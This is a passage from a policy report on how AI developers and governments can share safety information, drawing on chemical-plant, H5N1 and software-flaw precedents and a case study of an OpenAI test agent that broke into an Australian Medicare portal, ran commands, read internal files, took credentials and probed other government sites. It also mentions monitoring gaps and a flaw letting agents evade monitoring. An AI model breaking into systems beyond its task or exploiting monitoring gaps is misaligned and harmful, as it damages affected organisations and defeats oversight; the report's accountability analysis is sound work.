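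The same principle covers damage to a company's reputation. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator or reviewer may find a company's practices worrying even from a high-level summary. They argue that developers still benefit from finding such problems before they cause a serious incident. A company may disagree, but a practice isn't a trade secret just because disclosing it would be embarrassing.

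## How can information that could help attackers be shared?

A developer that finds its model could help someone make a biological weapon has good reason to warn people but keep the details secret, and it can often do both. In a full warning, the developer would explain that a danger exists, how large it is, and how someone could cause it. Most people who need protection can act without knowing the method, which is what an attacker mostly needs.

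### Danger, size and method

People who live near a chemical plant need to know that a toxic cloud could reach their homes, and how many people live in its path, so they can plan an evacuation or press the company to store less of the chemical. They can do this without knowing how to cause a leak. A business with a flaw in its software needs to know which version is unsafe and how serious the flaw is to decide how urgently to update, and working attack code would add little to that decision. A hospital can choose between AI models if it knows roughly how often each one's safeguards fail, without seeing the prompts that defeat them.

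Exact figures for how dangerous models are can help an attacker choose which one to use. If a regulator published precise scores for how much each of ten models helps with dangerous biology, an attacker could pick the most helpful one. The risk is greatest if that model has open weights, because its developer can't recall the copies people have downloaded. A broad band, such as "above the danger threshold", would inform the public nearly as well.

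Revealing where monitoring has gaps can be risky. A developer can safely say that it monitors 97% of its agents' actions. But if it adds that the other 3% take place on the system that prepares training data, an intruder learns where actions aren't monitored. An AI agent might learn this too, since developers train models on public text.

Researchers sometimes cannot estimate the size of a danger without describing the method of attack. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts a dispute over a 2005 paper that modelled a deliberate poisoning of the American milk supply. The researchers wanted to show how to protect the supply, but the government asked the journal not to publish. The journal went ahead, arguing that people should know about the danger and that open research makes them safer.

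### Chemical-accident plans

American plants that hold large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals must file a risk management plan with the EPA. The plan includes worst-case scenarios, which estimate how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. More than 15,000 plants had to file when the programme took effect in 1999. The EPA had intended to publish the plans online, hoping public pressure would make plants safer.

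The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for a target. The EPA left the scenarios off its website, but people could still request electronic copies under the Freedom of Information Act. In August 1999 Congress blocked such requests for at least a year and told the government to find a safer way to share the scenarios.

The government first had to assess the risks and benefits of disclosure. According to the Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), posting certain details online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime. But disclosure would also probably prevent many accidents, and people would use the information more if it were easy to get. The agencies didn't try to quantify either effect.

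The rule they issued in August 2000, which appears in eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), gives people several ways to learn about the danger:

- Anyone can enter an address online and learn whether a worst-case accident might reach it. The system also explains how to find out more.
- The public database includes less sensitive details, such as the wind speed a plant assumed and the safety systems that would limit a leak.
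- Anyone can read the full scenarios on paper in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors show identification and sign in. They can take notes but can't make copies.
- Officials can get electronic copies for their work, and the EPA can also give the scenarios to approved researchers.

A visitor can read the scenarios for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus any that could affect the area where they live or work. At ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read the scenarios for 15,000 or so plants. A hundred people working together could finish in 15 months, so the limit slows a lone attacker much more than an organised group.

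Officials and researchers can face criminal penalties if, without permission, they publish the scenarios or national or statewide rankings of plants based on them. The ban on rankings shows that the government treated information about the size of a danger as sensitive when it could help someone choose a target.

Hardly anyone uses the reading rooms. The EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* reports 36 visits from 2022 to 2024. When the EPA contacted several state and local agencies, none had recorded a visit. The EPA thinks a public right-to-know website has made visits largely unnecessary. But most rooms also require an appointment, and nobody can submit a request online. Twelve visits a year can't put much pressure on thousands of plants, though the scenarios may still help the fire services and emergency planners who receive them separately.

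#### The dispute since 2024

In 2024 the EPA widened access to other information about these plants. After industry groups raised security concerns, the agency took down an online tool that mapped nearly 12,000 of them, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) then proposed narrower access. Plants would no longer have to answer residents' requests, and people would have to rely on a tool without maps, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*.

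Two former federal officials defended tighter limits in a comment on the Heritage Foundation's website. They said the 2024 rule had alarmed plant operators and law enforcement because it made companies disclose information that many had previously treated as protected.

There is little evidence for the security risk. *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities* (Chernila and Pacenza, 2026) points out that the EPA said it was "not aware of any new data" linking public access to crime or deliberate releases. The EPA also cited a study that found no terrorist attacks on North American process plants (excluding pipelines and transport) since the 1970s. By contrast, a campaign coalition counted 66 accidents at plants covered by the programme in 2025. The lack of attacks might be partly due to the secrecy, and one successful attack could kill a great many people.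 But this supports restricting access to the worst-case scenarios more than removing a map of plants.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. H5N1 had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, though the true death rate may be lower because milder cases can go unnoticed. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch team, submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the American team, submitted his to *Nature*.

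The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members have security clearances, to review both papers. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes that the board had no legal power to stop publication or demand changes. In December 2011 its 23 members unanimously recommended that the journals publish the main findings but remove details that could help someone repeat the work.

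The chair said the board didn't want to withhold those details from people with a legitimate need for them, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The journals agreed to the redactions, but *Science* did so on condition that the government produce a written plan for giving the missing details to scientists who needed them.

The government never found a workable way to share the details with selected scientists. Someone would have had to decide which scientists qualified, in which countries, and then send them the details securely. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism and "no agency was willing to take it on".

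Pressure for full publication was also growing. After a February 2012 World Health Organization meeting in Geneva, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for the journals to publish the papers in full. The US government then asked the board to look at revised versions.

In March the board voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers didn't seem to show how to make a highly deadly virus that could spread through the air. Knowing about the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains, and withholding that information could damage international cooperation on flu.

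The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted the benefits, because existing surveillance couldn't spot a highly transmissible virus in time to stop it spreading. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Berns's account and the official one are compatible. The board had new evidence that the papers were less dangerous than it had thought, and it had learned that its preferred compromise wasn't available in practice. Both the majority and the dissenters said a way to share sensitive research was critically needed. AI developers and governments should therefore choose the recipients and set up the secure channel before a dangerous test result arrives.

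### Software flaws

Software companies have a more established system called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, which then has a fixed time to repair it. After that, the researcher publishes the details even if the company has done nothing. The deadline gives the company a reason to act, and customers eventually learn about the risk.

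Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw the team has reported. If the company releases a fix in time, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install it. In 2025 it also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. The public therefore learns about a flaw well before the technical details are published.

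A strict disclosure deadline can leave users exposed. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google later added a grace period of up to 14 days for fixes that were nearly ready.

Early warnings can also help attackers work out the method. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the system that matches website names to numerical addresses. Several companies released fixes together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw until he explained it in August, but one of them guessed most of the details within two weeks, and a security firm that knew them accidentally confirmed the guess. The warning still gave many organisations time to install the fix.

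Developers could use this system for flaws in the software around a model. For example, METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The two organizations could tell OpenAI and any other developer with a similar monitor, then publish the details once the companies had fixed the flaw. A trusted body would need to pass on such warnings, as the CERT Coordination Center does for ordinary software.

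Flaws in models themselves are harder to repair. A developer may block one way of getting around its safeguards, but a slightly different version may still work. Nobody can force people to update open weights they have already downloaded. For these flaws, the deadline should apply to publishing that the problem exists and how serious it is. The method should stay private until a repair has held up under testing.

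### Differential disclosure

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, propose a way for developers to share safety information with several audiences. Under *differential disclosure*, each audience gets a different part of it:

| Information | Recipients |
|---|---|
| How the company builds and uses its models, including computing power, training data and planned training runs | Government only |
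| Risks and harms, including test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts |
| Protective measures, including safeguards, monitoring and security | Government, participating developers and independent experts |

In a report on a safety incident, for example, a company would tell other developers what dangerous use occurred but not how it had trained the model. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own. Other developers and the experts might see reports without the company's name, but the government would normally know it. Developers could also limit what each part of government receives, perhaps telling a biosecurity agency about a capability without telling every department.

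Kolt and colleagues' scheme protects companies from rivals better than it protects the public from attackers. It keeps details of computing power from other developers but lets them see evidence that a model can help with dangerous biology. Developers may need some of this evidence to protect their own models, but each additional recipient could leak it. Kolt and colleagues recognise this risk and want recipients to have strong security. The scheme also gives nothing directly to the public, so it needs another tier for telling people whether a danger exists and how large it is.

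Kolt and colleagues suggested that governments could build the scheme into President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Parts of the idea have appeared elsewhere, including in the EU's code of practice, under which the European Commission receives more detail than the public. In March 2025 members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Their agreement resembles the exchange between developers that Kolt and colleagues wanted, but it is voluntary, and outsiders can't see how much the companies share.

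### One biological test, part by part

Suppose a developer asks 60 people with basic biology training to write a plan for a dangerous project. Half use its model with the safeguards switched off, and half have only the internet. Specialists mark the plans. Other testers then try to get the same help from the model with its safeguards on. The developer could divide the results like this:

| Part of the test | Public | Vetted experts | Regulator |
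|---|---|---|---|
| Which model it tested, when, and who ran the test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of participants and their general background | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overall benefit from using the model | Yes, but only a broad band if the weights are open | Exact figure | Exact figure |
| Benefit at each stage of the project | No | Yes, in a secure workspace | Yes |
| Questions and marking scheme | General description | Yes, in a secure workspace | On request |
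| The model's most dangerous answers | No | Two or three specialists, on site | Can inspect but not copy |
| How testers got round the safeguards | Whether they succeeded, and how often | Those who need it to check the repair | Immediately |
| A complete procedure for causing harm | No | No | No |

The public should normally get the overall result because it shows whether the company's safeguards are adequate for the risk. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who didn't.

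The results for each stage are more sensitive because they could show an attacker which parts of a project the model handles well and where to seek help elsewhere. But experts need these results to judge whether the model removes a serious obstacle or just saves time on easy work. The test questions should also stay private because a developer could train a later model on them, which would make the test useless.

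Testers can assess the model by grading its answers about separate steps of an attack, without combining them into a complete procedure. If the model produces a complete procedure anyway, two specialists should grade it independently before the developer destroys it. Later reviewers couldn't check the specialists' grades against the original, but keeping a copy would create a risk for as long as it existed.

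Charnock and colleagues' paper on outside testing describes safeguards that would suit the vetted experts. Companies can let them read documents in a room on site, give them accounts that expire automatically, and record which files they open. The chemical reading rooms have similar measures, but the vetted experts would also have time and software to analyse the results properly.

### When security becomes a pretext

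Officials or companies can cite security to hide mistakes, favouritism or a lack of clear rules. As with claims of commercial secrecy, outsiders can't easily check whether a security claim is justified without seeing the material. The US government's process for reviewing frontier models is the clearest recent example.

President Trump's June 2026 order assigned a group led by the National Security Agency to design the voluntary review. Developers would give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. The White House has kept the framework secret, even after Protect Democracy sued for it.

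De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, while officials were still writing the framework, an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and OpenAI had to limit the release of GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access to advanced models, but the government hadn't published how it chose them.

De Mooy accepts that governments should review models with dangerous hacking abilities and keep some of their tests secret. But she argues that developers and the public should know which capabilities lead to a review, how long it can last, who gets early access and how a company can appeal. American export controls have long worked this way. The government publishes limits for encryption strength and computer performance, so companies know when the rules apply, but it can keep its assessment methods classified.

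Publishing the whole framework could weaken security. A list of trusted partners could show hackers whom to attack to reach an unreleased model, and a detailed capability threshold could help a developer keep its model just below it. But officials can publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them, and they can pair a public threshold with secret test questions. Publishing the time limit or the appeal process seems much less likely to help an attacker.

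De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. If it restricted a model, it would have to say so promptly and give a reason. These figures wouldn't reveal how to misuse a model, but they would help people see whether the government treated companies consistently.

#### A reason for each redaction

SB 53 requires developers to explain their redactions, but just writing "security" isn't enough. A developer or agency should say how someone could use the withheld information, for example that it "would show an intruder which internal system our monitors don't cover", and publish the rest of the passage where possible. If the only harm it can describe is embarrassment or lost sales, the security exemption shouldn't apply.

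#### A cleared reviewer

An independent reviewer with security clearance and technical knowledge should be able to read the original and overrule a weak claim. Scientists and editors often can't make this judgement alone. Holtcamp describes a study of a virus in mice whose methods might have helped someone make smallpox more dangerous. Neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to the classified information they needed to assess that risk.

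The reviewer should publish how many redactions they checked and how many they rejected. For the government's own reviews of models, De Mooy suggests a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress if the agency in charge fails to report.

#### An expiry date

Limits on sharing information for security reasons can remain in place after the evidence for them is out of date. In 2026 the EPA still cited a Justice Department assessment from 2000 to support limits on information about chemical plants. If those limits had had an expiry date, the EPA would have had to produce a more recent assessment or release the information.

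How long information should stay secret depends on the danger of releasing it. The details of a software flaw might become public 30 days after a fix, while the location of a monitoring gap could stay secret until the developer closes it, with a review every six months. When the secrecy period for a biological method ends, the method should get a new review rather than be published automatically, since nobody can make it secret again once it is out.

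## What would each mechanism have revealed about one real incident?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an experimental model and had asked it how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model struggled to find the answer in the published statistics. It then discovered how to make the server run its commands, and used this to look through internal files and source code. Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, didn't notice.

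OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI took almost three months to tell anyone. The documents published since then make it possible to work out what each mechanism would have revealed.

### What happened, and when

Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives the date the agency first contacted OpenAI.

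| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff read the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
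| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology and a longer account |
| 6 October | OpenAI appears before a parliamentary inquiry |

The breach went undetected for about 55 days, and OpenAI took another 29 to report it. The company attributed the reporting delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the hearing, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, admitted that the response was "not good enough" and that it is better to share even partial information, as Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

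OpenAI's account has also changed. In the September email, it told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By 28 September, it was saying the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI discovered this later or left it out of the email.

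The list of affected websites grew too. On 24 September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the agents' contact with three other government sites "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI wrote that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a Victorian health reporting system, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that OpenAI later added a wildfire database in New South Wales. By 10 October there was a sixth site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

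The government reviewed the incident and published 18 recommendations in November, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that it didn't release its findings. The public accounts also don't appear to include the agent's transcript, a full list of the files it opened, or the names of those at OpenAI who decided to wait.

### Access on request

Until 10 September, an outsider would have had almost no chance of learning about the breach by asking. OpenAI had the agent's records from June and a written account from August, but as a private company it didn't have to answer requests. Services Australia may have had server logs that showed the agent's commands, but nobody there knew they were important, so a request for records of AI agents breaking into the portal would have found nothing.

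The agency held OpenAI's email from 10 September onward. A journalist who regularly asked government agencies for every security notice from an AI company could have found it, though probably only after Albanese's announcement.

Requests became useful once people knew about the breach. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the government's correspondence, and the minister released almost 100 pages on 23 November. The pages showed that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, and that government staff had worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

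These documents reveal more about the government's mistakes than about OpenAI's, because officials had only what the company sent them. The parliamentary inquiry could question OpenAI directly, but Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Kwon instead.

### Mandated disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that reporting such breaches is currently voluntary for companies, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The table shows how the main foreign rules would have applied if OpenAI first learned of the breach on 12 August.

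| Rules | Would the breach have counted? | Start of the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not, since nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk | Discovery | 27 August |
| New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027 | Probably not, for the same reasons | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 15 August at the earliest |
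| The EU's code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach, though the model was internal and the website was Australian | When the developer learns of its model's role | 17 August |

All three deadlines fall at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. However, New York's 72-hour period might not have started until September if OpenAI had argued that it was still checking the facts.

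An even bigger problem is that these reports would have gone to authorities in California, New York or Brussels, so OpenAI could have met its California deadline while Services Australia still had a flaw it didn't know about. A reporting law should also require the developer to warn the organisation its agent broke into, through a contact that someone monitors around the clock. Kwon said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations immediately, but OpenAI can change that policy.

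Australia plans its own reporting law. Albanese has presented the duty to report as settled, though the recommendation his government accepted was only to "consider" mandatory reporting. The proposal applies to misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, so it would probably have covered the Medicare breach even though the harm was small. The government hasn't set a deadline. Companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This would reward companies for searching their records thoroughly.

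No reporting deadline would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that delay, the law would also need to require monitoring or regular searches of old records.

### Joint review

OpenAI's embedded evaluators hadn't yet started work in June. If they had, they probably wouldn't have spotted this breach, since OpenAI later had to search billions of training and test runs to find it. But they might have noticed the conditions that made it possible. The agents had live internet access and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and no alert led staff to stop them.

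OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and that its current monitors would have caught the breach and urgently alerted staff. An evaluator could test the claim about monitors by running them on the June transcript and on altered versions in which the agent uses different commands.

The evaluator might not have been able to publish the result. Transluce can't publish findings about internal-only models such as this one, and OpenAI can remove confidential evidence from Apollo's reports. In either case, Services Australia would probably have depended on OpenAI for a warning.

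The outside review of the Hugging Face attack came close to covering the Medicare breach. It covered events from 26 June, eight days too late to include the breach, and its terms did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, and the reviewers made their last two visits that month. With a broader remit, the reviewers could have asked for a list of similar incidents.

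The Australian government's own review had a different advantage, because it had access to Services Australia's server logs. Investigators with both the logs and OpenAI's transcript could compare them command by command and see whether either was incomplete. The findings are still secret, so we can't know whether they did this. Services Australia also took part, although its own failure to notice the breach was one of the issues under review.

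OpenAI promised a task force with independent Australian experts to recommend policies for handling future incidents. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* doesn't mention any plan for the task force to investigate this one.

### How the mechanisms depend on each other

Payman could ask for the government's correspondence because OpenAI had reported the breach and Albanese had announced it. A report can also give investigators a reason to act. Australia's federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

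The correspondence made OpenAI's statements easier to check. Anyone can now compare the September email with the later account and see that they disagree about credentials. But only someone with access to OpenAI's internal records can find out when its staff learned about the credentials and whether they chose to leave them out. If a reviewer found that staff had left them out deliberately, the regulator could add a question about credentials to its reporting form.

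Journalists can also use requests to check on the regulator and the reviewer. A regulator might receive a report on time and leave it unread for a week, as could easily have happened with the email to Services Australia. Journalists could find this out by asking when officials opened the report and what they did next. Journalists could also ask for the agreement between a reviewer and a company to see which questions it left out.

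### What none of them would have caught

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because the Hugging Face attack prompted it to search older records, which it might never have done otherwise. The search goes back only to November 2025. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, but the reliability of that finding also depends on how well it searched.

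The organisations that agents break into can't always fill this gap. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI's agents used other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's logs may not have shown that the visits came from OpenAI. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the agent sent its requests through a tool that anyone can use.

Checking runs at random wouldn't help much either. If ten runs in a billion involved a break-in, a random sample of a million runs would have about a 1% chance of including any of them. So reviewers have to search for particular signs, such as a stolen password or an attempt to run commands on someone else's server, and they can miss types of misbehaviour they didn't think of.

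A developer and a reviewer can estimate how many break-ins they missed by searching separately. Suppose the developer finds 40 break-ins and the reviewer, using a different method, finds 30, including 24 of the developer's 40, or 60%. If the reviewer also found 60% of all the break-ins, there were about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so both searches probably missed about four. The true number could be much higher if some break-ins are hard for any method to find, or if nobody kept the records.

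### Matching information to mechanisms

Some of the costs below come from real cases, and the others are rough estimates. The first cost is what US agencies spent on the Freedom of Information Act in 2025 divided by the number of requests they received. The cost of searching old records is the least certain, because it relies on an unconfirmed report by Bot Mutiny that OpenAI's review costs more than $500,000 a day.

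| Information | Best mechanism | Main weakness | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular record, such as an email or a test transcript | Access on request | The requester has to know or guess that it exists | About $390 for an average US federal request; far more for a long technical record |
| Regular figures, such as monitoring coverage | Mandated disclosure | The company does its own counting | Perhaps one or two full-time staff per company, once it keeps suitable logs |
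| Notice of a serious incident | Mandated disclosure to the regulator and the organisation affected | The clock starts only when the developer notices | Perhaps a few days of staff time per report, plus the investigation |
| The cause of an incident | Joint review | The company can narrow the scope or remove evidence | For the Hugging Face review, about $400,000 worth of AI use, plus three reviewers' time |
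| Whether safeguards work | Joint review by embedded evaluators | They may not be able to publish what they find | Up to two years of one person's work for a pilot like Apollo's, with six people over four months |
| Incidents the developer missed | Joint review with a separate search of old records | It finds only what the reviewers know how to look for | Possibly more than $500,000 a day |
| Why managers delayed a report or released a model | Access on request by officials who can compel testimony | The public may never see the answers | Possibly millions of dollars in legal fees if the company resists |
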